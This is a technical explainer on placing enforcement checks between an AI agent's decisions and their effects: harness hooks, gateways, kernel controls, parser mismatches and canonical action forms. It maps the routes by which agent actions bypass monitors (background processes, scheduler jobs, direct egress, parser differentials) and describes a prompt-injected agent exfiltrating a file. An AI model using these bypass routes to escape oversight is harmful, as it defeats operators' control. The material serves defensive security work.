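# Where to intercept an agent's action: placing checks between a model's decision and its execution

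## How one proposed action becomes an effect

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools that let it read files, run commands, search the web or call a remote service. The software around the model is called the harness. Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The model only produces text, so when the agent changes a file or sends data off the machine, the harness or a program it started carries out the action.

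Someone who runs an agent will often want to check whether a command may run or a file may go to a particular server before the model's decision takes effect. This is difficult because the software in between has several layers, and each handles a different description of the same action: first text, then a function with arguments, then a series of requests to the operating system, then network packets. A check can judge only the description that reaches it and stop only the actions that pass through its layer.

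### One command, followed to the end

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to publish a software package as version 2.4.1 if its tests pass. The project already has a release script, `release.sh`.

The harness builds a prompt from the user's message, its standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends it to the model. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model then returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). A call to the Codex shell tool contains the function's name, an identifier and a string of arguments that holds the command and the working directory. Here the command is `./release.sh 2.4.1`.

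So far nothing has happened outside the conversation. The harness now parses the call, finds the function named `shell` and passes the arguments to the code that implements it. This step is called dispatch. The shell tool starts a new process for the script, and from then on the harness mostly waits.

A process must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. Each request to the kernel is a system call. On Linux, `execve` starts a program, `openat` opens a file and `connect` opens a connection. The script uses `execve` to start the test runner. When the tests pass, it starts git, which writes a commit into the repository's files. It then starts an upload client, which connects to the package registry over HTTPS and sends the archive. Network traffic that leaves the machine is called egress. Finally, the script adds a job to the system's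 scheduler, such as a nightly check that the new version is still available. After the script exits, the harness appends the script's printed output to the prompt, and the model reports that version 2.4.1 is out.

The model produced one short string, which had four different effects. On another run it might have issued the steps one at a time, and a check at dispatch would then have had four calls to inspect instead of one. *AgentLoupe* (2026), which presents a monitoring tool for agents, notes that the same request expands into a different set of system actions on each run.

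Another common component, the gateway, is a proxy between the harness and its tool servers, which are separate programs that offer it tools, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If the project published through such a server, the request would pass through the gateway with the tool's name and the version number in its body. Here the shell tool runs locally, so a gateway would receive nothing.

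### What is visible at each point

| Point | Visible for `./release.sh 2.4.1` | Not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | The requested tool and command, with any explanation the model wrote alongside | The script's contents; whether anything will run |
| Dispatch | The parsed tool name and arguments, the working directory, the earlier conversation | The commands inside the script, unless the check opens the file |
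| System calls | The programs the script starts, the files they open, the addresses they contact | The user's request; which tool call caused an event; the contents of the encrypted upload |
| Network | The registry's address, the time and size of the upload | The commit, the scheduled job, whether the tests passed |

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), a framework for measuring which actions a control checks, describes the same trade-off in general terms. A check in the harness has access to the tool name, arguments and session. A check in the kernel has access to file paths, network endpoints and the history of each process, but not the tool or session identity, and it must also filter out events from programs unrelated to the agent. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls the gap between these views a semantic gap. In its example, one monitor records a successful "execute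 script" call while another records a bash process writing to a file, and neither record shows whether the write was part of the task the user requested.

The dispatch row is probably the easiest to misjudge. `./release.sh 2.4.1` is a complete tool call and looks like a full account of the action, but it only names the file that contains the commit and the upload. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly this case, a git commit inside a script that the agent wrote earlier, to show what tool-call checks miss. A check could open `release.sh` and read it, which works for a short script but gets harder once the script calls a build tool with its own configuration and plugins.

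The network row depends on the proxy. An ordinary proxy passes encrypted traffic along without reading it, while one that decrypts can inspect the request. Even then, what it can pass on for a decision may depend on the request's format. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tested an egress proxy that could pass on the destination and the top-level fields of a JSON body. A package archive is not normally JSON, so a proxy of that design could pass on little beyond the destination.

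### Output and side effects

A tool's output is what it returns to the harness, usually some text and an exit code. The tool's side effects are the lasting changes it makes. The output of `release.sh` might be a single line stating that version 2.4.1 is published, while its side effects are a commit, a public package, a scheduled job and any files the tests left behind. The output may not match the side effects. The script could print its success line after a failed upload, or create the scheduled job without mentioning it.

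Bolin similarly notes that an agent's output includes more than its final message, because its tool calls can modify the local environment, and that a coding agent's main output is often the code on the user's disk. A filter on the final message therefore runs too late and checks the wrong output.

Undoing the damage afterwards is only a partial solution. Claude Code saves copies of files before it edits them and can rewind to an earlier point. According to Anthropic, though, rewinding restores a file changed by a shell command only if Claude had edited that file with its own editing tools earlier in the conversation. Publishing the public package is harder to undo, since other people may have downloaded it within minutes. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for runtime checks, gives this irreversibility as a reason to intercept actions before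 they execute, since text can be filtered before it is shown but tool calls have immediate and often permanent effects.

### Why the check sits outside the model

The easiest control to add would be a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "never publish unless the tests pass." Many projects write such rules in a file that the harness loads into the prompt, typically named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes these files as context, not enforced configuration. It recommends using a hook to block an action regardless of what the model decides. A hook is a place in the harness where added code runs before the tool does.

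The evidence supports that advice. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared the instructions in such files with commits that coding agents had made in public repositories. Mean compliance over 2,053 testable instructions was 59.8%, with a sharp split between instructions that agents always followed and instructions they never followed. The instructions were whatever rules the projects had written down, so the figure does not estimate how often an agent would publish a package with failing tests, but it does show that writing a rule down is a weak guarantee. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that compliance with even a trivial instruction tended to fall as the agent wrote more code within a session, and a release usually comes at the end of a session.

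Unlike those ordinary lapses, prompt injection is deliberate. Someone places instructions in a web page, a README file or a tool's result, and the model follows them when it reads the text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to how language models work. Programmers fixed SQL injection by having the database keep a query separate from the data it operates on. Current language models enforce no such boundary inside a prompt; they predict the next token from all the text so far. He doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection completely, and recommends constraining what the system can do with deterministic safeguards, which contain no language model. In the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), across the models tested without defences, attacks compromised the agent in an average of 19.6%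 of runs according to a model acting as judge, and 15.4% according to a rule-based test.

A check outside the model lacks some of the model's context. The model has read the repository and can probably identify which command runs "the tests". An outside check can't, unless someone has supplied that information. In their ActPlane study, Zheng and colleagues examined 1,127 rules from instruction files that concerned observable system behaviour or file contents, and found that only 26.4% included everything needed to enforce them. Enforcing the rest required information from the project or the current task. An outside check therefore applies rules more reliably than the model, but often has less of the information needed to interpret them.

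### Intercept, evaluate, commit

An enforcement point is a place where software evaluates a policy and can allow an action or stop it. Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on an agent that a hidden prompt had led to send a system file to an outside server. The tool recorded the whole chain of events and a second model recognised the attack, but the transfer had already happened. A monitor of that kind is useful for investigation, but it is not an enforcement point because it cannot stop the action.

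*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) formally describes the enforcement cycle. The monitor keeps a state *s* that records whatever the policy depends on, which in the example is whether the tests have passed since the last code change. The agent proposes a tool call *t*.

1. **Intercept.** The monitor suspends the call before it runs.
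2. **Evaluate.** The monitor computes *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), the state that the call would produce, and applies a policy Π that maps *s′* to Allow or Block.
3. **Commit.** On Allow, the tool runs and *s′* becomes the new state. On Block, the monitor discards *s′*, keeps *s* and returns an explanation so that the agent can try something else.

The monitor relies on Δ, the prediction of what a call will do. If the agent runs the tests in one call and uploads in the next, the prediction is easy, because the first call updates the state and the monitor can then check the second against the policy. If the agent instead calls `./release.sh 2.4.1`, the monitor has to predict what a whole script will do from its name. It can assume the worst and block the call, since no tests have passed yet, assume the best and allow it, or try to analyse the file.

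The same cycle can run at the level of system calls, where the prediction is much simpler. By the time the script tries to start the upload client, the test runner has finished and its exit code has been recorded. ActPlane enforces rules of this form in the kernel. For instance, it can kill a git commit unless a test command has already exited successfully, though someone still has to specify which command that is.

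Toyoda and colleagues use three terms for the result of placing a check. An action is checked if it crosses an enforcement point, bypassed if it takes effect without crossing one, and prevented if some mechanism outside the policy blocks it, such as a firewall that refuses all direct connections. By these definitions, a dispatch check on `release.sh` covers the test runner and git, because both start and finish within the call that the check approved. This is true even if the check read only a file name, since "checked" does not mean that the decision was right. The upload and the scheduled job bypass the check, and are two of the 15 paths to an effect that Toyoda and colleagues list.

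A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault occurs when something changes after the system checks it but before the system uses it. If a user approves `./release.sh 2.4.1` and another process rewrites the script before the shell opens it, the shell runs commands that nobody approved.

### The reference monitor

The standard for judging an enforcement point is much older than language models. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described what this would take. Anderson's panel assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run their own programs. An agent with a shell tool is in much the same position because it works with its user's permissions and can write and run code.

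The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that validates every attempt by a program to reach another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three requirements:

- **It must always be invoked.** If some programs can run with the monitor suspended, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard.
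- **It must be tamper-proof.** Anyone who can alter the monitor can make its decisions worthless.
- **It must be small enough to analyse and test completely.** Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson illustrated these requirements with a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that protection suspended, including while it was working on a user's behalf, so the hardware check was not always invoked. The operating system itself could not qualify as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

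Agent harnesses can fail in similar ways. A hook that guards the shell tool runs once, when the harness starts `release.sh`, and does not run again when the script calls git or the upload client. The hook is also not tamper-proof if its code or settings are in a directory the agent can write to. Errico treats the whole orchestration layer, including its control logic, as possibly compromised. Read strictly, this assumption would count against any check inside the harness. It seems too strong for the ordinary case, because injected text changes what the model requests but does not change the harness's code. The assumption is fair once the agent can edit the harness's files.

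A rule that compares a file path with a short list easily meets Anderson's requirement that a check be small enough to test completely. A second language model that reviews each action, as in Claude Code's auto mode, may catch things that no list would, but nobody can test it completely.

Of the requirements on a monitor, being always invoked depends most on placement, and researchers doing formal work tend to assume it. Solko-Breslin and colleagues adopt the standard threat model, in which the attacker knows the policy and can influence what the agent reads but cannot bypass or disable the monitor. Their guarantees about policy violations depend on that condition. A check at dispatch doesn't meet it, because the upload inside `release.sh` bypasses the check.

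## Listing the ways an agent can act and which ones a check sees

To know whether a check is always invoked, its owner needs a list of everything the agent can do. For `release.sh`, reading the script was enough to produce the list. An agent with a shell, some remote tools and a few helper programs on the same machine can change things in many more ways, some of which involve no tool call.

For guardscope, Toyoda and colleagues compiled a general list of 15 action paths, each a route from the model's decision to its effect. They derived which paths cross an enforcement point under each of eight ways of placing a check, then tested part of the result on running software. The list is probably the most useful part of the study for anyone who has to place a check. The verdicts on which paths cross an enforcement point are less dependable, since most come from analysis alone and a few do not hold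 for particular products.

### The 15 paths

Three kinds of action run inside the harness's own process. The harness may run a function whose effect never leaves memory, such as a calculator tool. A tool's code may also open a file or a network connection without starting another program. Toyoda and colleagues call this a direct-origin operation and give the example of Claude Code's tools for reading, writing and editing files. Finally, some harnesses act on the model's text without any tool call. Aider, a coding assistant, finds edits in the model's reply and applies them, so a check at tool dispatch never runs.

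An agent can also act through other programs in three ways. It can run a subprocess that starts and finishes within one tool call. It can start a background process, such as a development server, that keeps running after the call returns, and no check at dispatch covers what that process does later. It can also give a job to a scheduler or another service that was already running, such as cron or Docker. The service runs the job outside the process tree that the harness started, so the job is hard to trace to the agent.

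Code can open a network connection directly, as the upload client in `release.sh` does. It can also contact an intermediary on the same machine, such as a database behind a local socket, which either acts on the request or relays it.

Tool servers take up six paths because harnesses communicate with them in several ways:

- The harness sends a tool call over HTTP, usually to a remote server.
- The harness starts the server as a child process and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (stdio).
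- The harness uses another local channel, such as a Unix socket.
- A function inside the harness makes its own call to a tool server, so that one tool call wraps another.
- The harness sends a request that is not a tool call, such as an MCP request to read a resource.
- The server sends a request back to the harness, for instance to query the model or to ask the user something.

The last path is delegation to another agent, which may share the first agent's dispatch code or have its own.

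The researchers built the list from the routes they found in real harnesses. They and two AI models each proposed candidates, reviewed the other proposals and agreed on a common version. This is a reasonable way to collect candidates, but agreement does not show that the list is complete. For example, it has no entry for an agent that controls a desktop by pointing and clicking, where the program in the window performs the action, though one could perhaps stretch "local intermediary" to fit. *Metis* (Yu, 2026), a runtime for software agents, has a separate check for this kind of input that verifies which application is in front. Yu concedes that the check does not establish what the click was meant to do.

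*ZeroGate* (2026), a proposed gate for agent actions, also includes retries and alternate credentials among the routes a gate has to cover. An agent could retry an action or use a second credential on almost any of the 15 paths, so these work better as questions to ask about each path than as two additional paths.

### Eight designs and what they should cover

The baseline is a harness with no check. Three of the designs use a gateway. The first handles tool calls over HTTP and leaves the rest of the network open. The second also blocks all direct egress, and the third adds to this by sending the local tool servers' traffic through the gateway. All three can use the same gateway product, because they differ in what the surrounding deployment routes or blocks.

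Another three designs put the check inside the harness. One uses the harness's own permission system, one adds a gateway to that system, and one runs a policy engine at the dispatch hook, where it can examine argument values. The eighth design puts the check in the kernel.

The table gives the outcomes Toyoda and colleagues derived. It leaves out the baseline, which checks nothing, and merges the three in-harness designs because their outcomes are identical. A dash means the path bypasses the check.

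| Path | Plain gateway | Gateway, egress blocked | All tool servers through gateway | In-harness checks | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-memory tool | – | – | – | checked | – |
| Direct-origin operation | – | – | – | – | checked |
| Model text acted on without a tool call | – | depends | depends | – | checked |
| Subprocess | – | – | – | checked | checked |
| Background process | – | – | – | – | checked |
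| Scheduler or service job | – | – | – | – | depends |
| Direct network connection | – | prevented | prevented | – | checked |
| Local intermediary | – | – | – | – | checked |
| Tool call over HTTP | checked | checked | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool call over stdio | – | – | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool call over another local channel | – | – | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool call wrapped in another | depends | depends | depends | – | checked |
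| Non-tool request to a server | depends | depends | depends | – | checked |
| Request from a server | – | – | – | – | checked |
| Delegation to another agent | depends | depends | depends | depends | checked |

A plain gateway checks one path, the harness's permission system checks five, and a control in the kernel checks 13. The only path the kernel control definitely misses is a function whose effect stays in memory. It checks a scheduled job only if it has a hook on the program that eventually runs the job.

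"Depends" means that the result varies with how the deployment is wired. A gateway checks a wrapped call only if the wrapping function sends the inner call through the gateway. A check covers a sub-agent's actions if the sub-agent shares the parent's dispatch code or inherits the parent's rules. Yu tested inheritance in Metis, where a sub-agent receives a copy of the parent's permission gate and a reduced list of tools. Metis blocked a forbidden action when both protections were in place, but the sub-agent carried it out when both were removed.

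Five paths bypass every design with less coverage than the kernel: direct-origin operations, local intermediaries, scheduled jobs, background processes and requests from a server. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining those designs gives the policy more detail to inspect but no more coverage. For example, installing both a harness and a gateway does not help check an action that reaches neither.

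That conclusion is sound for the five paths but too broad as a general rule. Blocking egress prevents direct connections, which an in-harness check alone does not do, so combining the two stops more than either. The table is also slightly inconsistent, because it marks wrapped calls and non-tool requests as bypassing the combined harness-and-gateway design, although the same gateway alone might check both. Those two entries should at least read "depends". Adding a gateway to a harness check can therefore increase coverage somewhat, depending on how the deployment routes its traffic.

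The counts can also mislead, because the 15 paths are not equally common or dangerous. An agent that has no shell, runs no local code and reaches a handful of remote tools over HTTP may have only one or two of them, and a plain gateway could cover nearly everything it does. The same gateway would miss most of what a coding agent does. Anyone using the table should first cross out the paths their agent does not have, then consider whether to remove any of the others from the agent, since a path it cannot use needs no check.

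Commercial and open-source controls tend to cover only a few of the ways an agent can act. When Toyoda and colleagues classified existing systems, gateways formed the largest group, and ActPlane was the only control they found that enforces policy from the kernel. They based most of these classifications on source code or documentation, without running the product. For each path, they identify what the control would have to intercept, look for code that does so, and record a verdict with the file that supports it. They allow a verdict of "uncertain", which seems right because the answer depends so much on configuration.

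### How the researchers tested it

The test ran 15 fixed actions on each design. Seven were tool calls, over HTTP and stdio. The other eight were file writes, process starts, direct network connections and access to credentials. The actions exercise only four of the 15 paths, and the matching totals are a coincidence.

The software injected the same recorded actions into a real harness each time, without a live model, so that a difference between two runs came from the placement of the check. Khan (2026) argues for the same approach in *Stop Means Stop*, a study of the approval and cancellation features of agent frameworks. Those features belong to the framework, so a model would only add randomness to the measurement.

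Toyoda and colleagues recorded activity on the host with Tracee instead of relying on the control's own log to establish what had happened. Tracee is a sensor that uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs at chosen points inside the kernel. None of the components under test could select or modify the sensor. The researchers then compared the kernel record with the control's log. An action that appeared in the kernel record but had no matching decision had bypassed the check. A reported denial counted only if the kernel record showed no trace of the action.

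Before each measurement, the software also sent one action that the policy had to refuse. The run went ahead only if the control refused it and logged the refusal. Without this step, a control that was still loading its policy could miss early actions and appear to have a gap in its coverage. The step would also be useful in production, where there is a risk that a control has started but is not yet enforcing anything.

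Most runs used Pi, an open-source coding harness. The gateway was part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and ActPlane was the kernel control. To check whether the results were specific to Pi, the researchers repeated the plain-gateway test with a second harness, OpenClaw, and got identical counts. They did not compare harnesses for the other designs.

### Seven checked, eight missed

The gateway designs behaved as predicted. The plain gateway recorded decisions only for HTTP tool calls. Blocking egress prevented both direct network connections, and routing the local servers through the gateway meant it covered the stdio calls too.

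The combined design, with a harness permission check and a gateway, checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without a policy decision. The gateway gave the policy more detail about some of the tool calls but did not cover any action that the harness check had missed.

ActPlane also checked seven actions and missed eight. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message sent over UDP, a protocol that needs no prior connection. It checked the file, process and credential actions and the other network actions, and killed one process that the policy did not permit.

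ActPlane therefore covered exactly the actions that the harness and gateway had missed, except the UDP message. Together, the two sets of checks would have reached 14 of the 15 actions. Toyoda and colleagues did not run them together, so this figure is inferred from separate runs, but it supports their recommendation to combine a harness check with a kernel check well. The two layers would still need a way to share information, since a system call does not identify the task it serves. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes one way to do this, which is to intercept system calls and send the unfamiliar ones to a language model along with the task and the tool call that led to them.

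The ActPlane run also shows that a working control can cover fewer paths than its position allows. According to the derived table, a check in the kernel covers tool calls over both HTTP and stdio, but ActPlane covered neither. Toyoda and colleagues attribute this to its hooks, since a kernel control can check only the events it has hooked, and they treat 13 paths as an upper limit. Even so, they report that the runs confirmed the derived outcomes under every design. That is generous for the kernel, where two of the four tested paths came out differently from the table. A buyer should ask which events a kernel control hooks, and on which kernel versions, because ActPlane's programs failed to load on two of the versions the researchers tried.

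### Problems with the verdicts

The table has 120 combinations of eight designs and 15 paths, but only four paths were tested, which covers 32 combinations. The other 88, including every entry marked "depends", are inferred from how the software works. Much of that reasoning is convincing. For example, it is hard to see how a gateway could check a file write that never reaches it. But the ActPlane result gives some reason to doubt the untested entries in the kernel column.

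The table lists subprocesses as covered by in-harness checks, yet every process start in the runs bypassed those checks. This apparent contradiction seems to arise because subprocess execution was not among the four tested paths. The process starts apparently came from code already running inside the harness, so the permission system had no shell call to inspect. If so, the study did not measure the most common case in a coding agent, in which the model asks for a shell command and the harness runs it.

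An action counts as checked even if the decision about it was wrong, so a policy that allowed everything would get the same coverage score as a careful one, as long as it recorded a decision each time. The controls denied a few actions during the runs, which shows that they could refuse an action but not how often they would refuse the right one. Toyoda and colleagues leave that question to later work.

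#### File tools

The table's most doubtful entry is direct-origin operations. Toyoda and colleagues define these as operations that give the harness no dispatch to inspect, and use Claude Code's file tools as the example, but those tools do go through dispatch. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook can run before any tool call and block it, and it can select the tools for editing and writing files by name. Anthropic also provides a sample hook that refuses edits to protected files. Pi also allows this kind of check. Its *Extensions* page describes an event that can block a tool before it runs, and suggests using it to protect certain paths from being overwritten.

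The category makes more sense if it includes only files that code inside the harness writes without any tool call mentioning them, such as a cache or a plugin's log. A harness check receives nothing about these writes, so they belong among the paths that avoid every check below the kernel. When the model calls a file tool with arguments that name the file, the check has the information it needs, so that write doesn't belong there.

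A check on the file tool covers only one way to change a file, however. The agent may be able to make the same change with a shell command, and a different check may apply there. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined three command-line agents and found that boundaries applied to individual tools and not to the whole process. Claude Code's optional sandbox has the opposite gap. According to Anthropic, it confines shell commands and the programs they start, while the file tools, local MCP servers and hooks run outside it. Yu concludes that a permission gate should report which routes to an effect it covers, since tools with equivalent effects can pass through different checks.

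#### Requests from a server

The table also lists requests from a tool server as bypassing every check below the kernel. This is already wrong for one kind of request in Claude Code, where a hook can decline a server's attempt to ask the user for input.

In its July 2026 release, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project replaced requests that a server starts on its own. A server that needs input now indicates this in its reply to the harness's call, and the harness repeats the call with the input attached. The exchange therefore follows the same route as an ordinary tool call, where a gateway could inspect it. The project also deprecated sampling, the feature that lets a server query the model through the harness, but promised to keep it working for at least twelve months. For now, an inventory needs to record which version each server uses.

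The same release requires each HTTP request to name its method in a header, so a gateway can distinguish a tool call from a request to read a resource without parsing the body. The gateway still needs a rule for resource reads.

#### Possible and frequent bypasses

Because the test replays chosen actions, it can show that a bypass exists but cannot estimate how often a model would use it. Khan first tested six frameworks without a model and found that in five of them, an approval pause failed to stop another action in the same step. To measure how often this happens, he then ran live models on unmodified frameworks, and the fault appeared in 215 of 1,200 runs. It did not occur on a more natural set of customer-service tasks, because the models made their changes one at a time, but a prompt injection could reliably trigger it.

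An operator could use guardscope's results in a similar way. If the concern is an honest agent's mistakes, the paths it uses most deserve attention first. But an attacker who can influence what the agent reads can aim for an unchecked path, so that path can be a risk even if the agent rarely uses it in ordinary work.

### The inventory for `release.sh`

The release script has four effects, which fall on three paths. Using the derived table, they would turn out as follows:

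| Effect | Path | Plain gateway | Gateway, egress blocked | Harness permissions | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test run | Subprocess | bypassed | bypassed | checked | checked |
| Commit | Subprocess | bypassed | bypassed | checked | checked |
| Upload | Direct network connection | bypassed | prevented | bypassed | checked |
| Nightly job | Scheduler job | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | depends |

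The harness column marks the commit as checked and the upload as bypassed, even though the permission check had no more information about the commit than about the upload. The entries differ because Toyoda and colleagues classify a connection that a subprocess opens as direct egress. In a practical inventory, it would be better to note beside each "checked" what the check could read. Here it could read only the script's name and the version number, which is not enough to judge either effect.

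Blocking egress prevents the upload, but it also prevents the release the user asked for. The operator could add an exception for the package registry, but the upload would then go through unchecked unless the egress proxy applies its own policy, and its entry would change from "prevented" to "bypassed". Alternatively, the operator could remove the upload from the script and offer publishing as a tool on a remote server. The upload would then be a tool call over HTTP, which even a plain gateway checks, and the gateway could read the version number.

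That change works only if the old route is closed. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposed standard for authorising high-risk actions, requires a deployment to identify every component that can produce a protected effect, so the inventory starts with the effect rather than the agent. Here the protected effect is a new public version of the package, and any program that holds the registry's publishing credential can produce it. If a copy of the credential remains in a file that the script can read, the upload client may still work, and the gateway's rule then protects only one of two routes. Moving the credential to the tool server closes the other route for any program the agent might have used to publish.

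The operator should then test the arrangement. *ZeroGate* recommends trying to call the destination directly with the agent's actual credentials, then stopping the gate to confirm that no other worker can carry out the protected action. For the release, both attempts to publish should fail. If either succeeds, the inventory is missing a path.

The nightly job would still be uncovered. The operator could deny the agent access to the scheduler, or use a kernel control and confirm that its hooks cover the job when it runs. Until then, the path should stay in the inventory, clearly labelled, and should not count towards any claim of coverage. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recommends treating such channels as unknown, so an empty log is not evidence that the agent scheduled nothing.

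## Checking the model's output before it becomes a call

The earliest place to check an action is in the model's output, before the harness passes anything to a tool. For the release, that output is a request to run `./release.sh 2.4.1`, perhaps with a sentence explaining why. A check here can cover any action that begins with the model's text, including edits that never become a tool call. But it examines only the text, which several other programs still have to interpret before anything runs.

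### From text to a tool call

Many harnesses, including Codex, use structured function calling. Each tool has a schema for its arguments, and the model writes the arguments in JSON, a text format for named values. In the interface that OpenAI's *Function calling* describes, a response can contain zero, one or several calls, and the application has to parse each call's argument string. OpenAI's optional strict mode makes the arguments match the schema, with every declared field present and no others. It doesn't check whether the values are right, so a correctly formatted version number can still be the wrong one.

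Other harnesses extract calls from ordinary text. One common format puts the model's thought, the tool's name and the arguments on separate lines. The harness has to determine where a call begins and ends, and whether a call inside an explanation is only an example.

With streaming, the arguments arrive in fragments while the model is still writing. The client should join the fragments and parse them only once the block closes, according to Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming*. By default the API validates each argument before sending it, but developers can turn this off for speed, and the joined text may then be invalid JSON. A response can also reach its length limit in the middle of an argument. Some parsers try to repair incomplete text, which is risky. In *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) cut off a set of arguments in the middle of the number 12,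 and one parser returned 1. A check should wait for the complete call and refuse an incomplete one.

### What the text contains and omits

A check on the output receives the model's exact wording, any reasons it gave and all the calls it proposed in that turn. If the model proposes reading a credentials file and uploading an archive, the check can refuse both together before either is dispatched, which avoids the fault Khan found in approval pauses.

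The model's output omits anything that other software adds later, such as default arguments. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz surveyed 5,778 tools on 106 public MCP servers and found that 10.7% of the tools declared a default value. If `release.sh` picks the next version number when it receives none, the model can write just `./release.sh`, and the check has no version to examine. Developers may also supply arguments in code. OpenAI recommends this for values the application already has, such as the order number for a refund. That is good advice for reliability, but the model's output then contains a refund request without an order number.

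Paths are incomplete too. `./release.sh` refers to different files in different working directories, and the name may be a link to a file elsewhere. The text also does not include the script's contents.

### Two parsers, one call

The main fault at this layer is that several programs parse the same output and may read it differently. The provider's API, a gateway, the harness, the check and the tool may each use a different library, and the JSON standard leaves some choices to the library, such as how to handle duplicate names. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz showed that the check can therefore approve one call while the tool runs another and the audit log records only the approved one.

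The official Go library for MCP had a fault of this kind. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-27896 Detail* records that the library ignored capitalisation in field names, although the protocol defines exact names. A gateway that followed the protocol could have inspected a different message from the one the library acted on. Version 1.3.1 replaced the decoder, but according to Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, the new one differed from other parsers in another way until a later release fixed that too. Fixing one parser at a time is therefore not a dependable remedy.

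An attacker would usually need to control a component between the model and the tool, because none of the ten models in the study wrote an ambiguous field name into the call itself, at least where the researchers could inspect the raw text. The exception is an argument containing JSON for the tool to parse later, since the models often copied such text exactly. Even without an attacker, 558 of 4,693 deployed schemas produced different arguments or verdicts in different components.

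The researchers tested five defences against an attacker who knew how each one worked. For one pairing of check and tool, 361 of 7,412 crafted inputs got a forbidden action through when there was no defence.

- **Validating the arguments against the schema** still let 352 through.
- **Parsing at the check but forwarding the original text** let all 361 through, because the tool parsed the text again.
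- **Comparing two parsers** caught only the disagreements between those two.
- **The provider's strict mode** constrained what the model generated, but could not cover changes made afterwards.
- **Sharing one parse between the check and the tool** let none through.

In the shared design, the software parses each call once, including any JSON inside an argument. It keeps only the fields in the approved schema and fills in defaults. The check examines the resulting object, and the tool runs on that same object. If the tool runs in another process, the check sends the object in a standard form that every parser reads alike, with a cryptographic seal that covers the call's identifier. The design blocked none of 1,120 harmless calls.

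The researchers' version parses an argument as JSON only if the schema marks it as JSON. They found no schema that did, so the operator has to add the marking. This version also doesn't check types, so the operator still needs a separate validator to check arguments against the schema.

### Faramesh's canonical action representation

A canonical form is a single standard way of writing something that could be written in several ways. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) applies this idea to agent actions. Fatmi works for the company that develops Faramesh, a system for authorising actions before they run.

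Faramesh first parses the model's proposal *I* and discards any explanation. It then fills in defaults, replaces operation names with terms from a fixed vocabulary and puts the fields in a fixed order to produce the canonical action *Â* = Canon(*I*). A hash function turns this action into a short fingerprint, *h* = H(*Â*), which can tie an approval to it. The policy engine evaluates *Â*, not the model's original text, using the policy *P* and the system's state *S*, and returns permit, defer or deny.

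A canonical action has seven fields. For the release, they might look like this:

| Field | Script run through the shell | Publishing through a dedicated tool |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The agent, for this user | The agent, for this user |
| Target | The local machine | The package registry |
| Operation | run | publish |
| Resource | `release.sh` | The package |
| Parameters | 2.4.1 | version: 2.4.1 |
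| Blast radius (scope of impact) | Unknown unless someone has classified the script | Public |
| Context | The working directory | The release environment |

The publishing tool provides useful information for a policy check, while the shell version is tidy but only names a script. Fatmi acknowledges that canonicalisation does not cover a tool's implicit side effects or resolve a vague request.

In Fatmi's example, a `deploy` call for the payments service in "prod" and a `release` call for the same service in "production" convert to the same canonical form, so one rule covers both. All 10,000 trials in a repeatability test gave the same hash, and the conversion took a median of 0.42 milliseconds. These results show that the conversion is fast and consistent, but not that it groups the right actions together.

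Grouping equivalent proposals is the hard part. Fatmi requires any two proposals with the same effects to have the same canonical form, but no algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs have the same effects. In practice, someone has to maintain a list of equivalent names, and a mistake in that list is a security fault. If the list treats `release` and `deploy` as equivalent, but one company's `release` also notifies customers, permission to `deploy` would cover more than the policy's author intended.

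Canonicalisation can also remove something that matters. Fatmi shows three versions of an email call with the same canonical form, although one has an extra field and a trailing space in the message. That's harmless in an email, but a trailing space can change the meaning of a line in a script. The tool therefore has to run the canonical action, not the original request.

Fatmi's paper is unclear about whether the tool receives the canonical action or the original request. Its control model forwards the canonical action for execution, but in a later passage the authorisation service stays out of the data path and carries no payloads. If the tool receives the original request with a permit attached, it has to convert the request again, compare the hash and run the converted version. Running the original text would repeat the design that let through all 361 inputs in Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz's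 test.

### The shell parses the command again

A shared JSON parse does not determine what a shell command will do, because other programs still have to parse the command string. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, collected 47,828 shell calls from real coding sessions on Windows. They replayed the calls up to the point of execution and compared the command each program received with the one the model had written.

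Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the calls most likely to be affected, meaning those with embedded blocks of text, pairs of backslashes or at least 1,000 characters. Most of the changes merged pairs of backslashes, and in 80.7% of those cases the wrong action ran without any reported error. No attacker was involved. On Linux, the same tool changed no calls.

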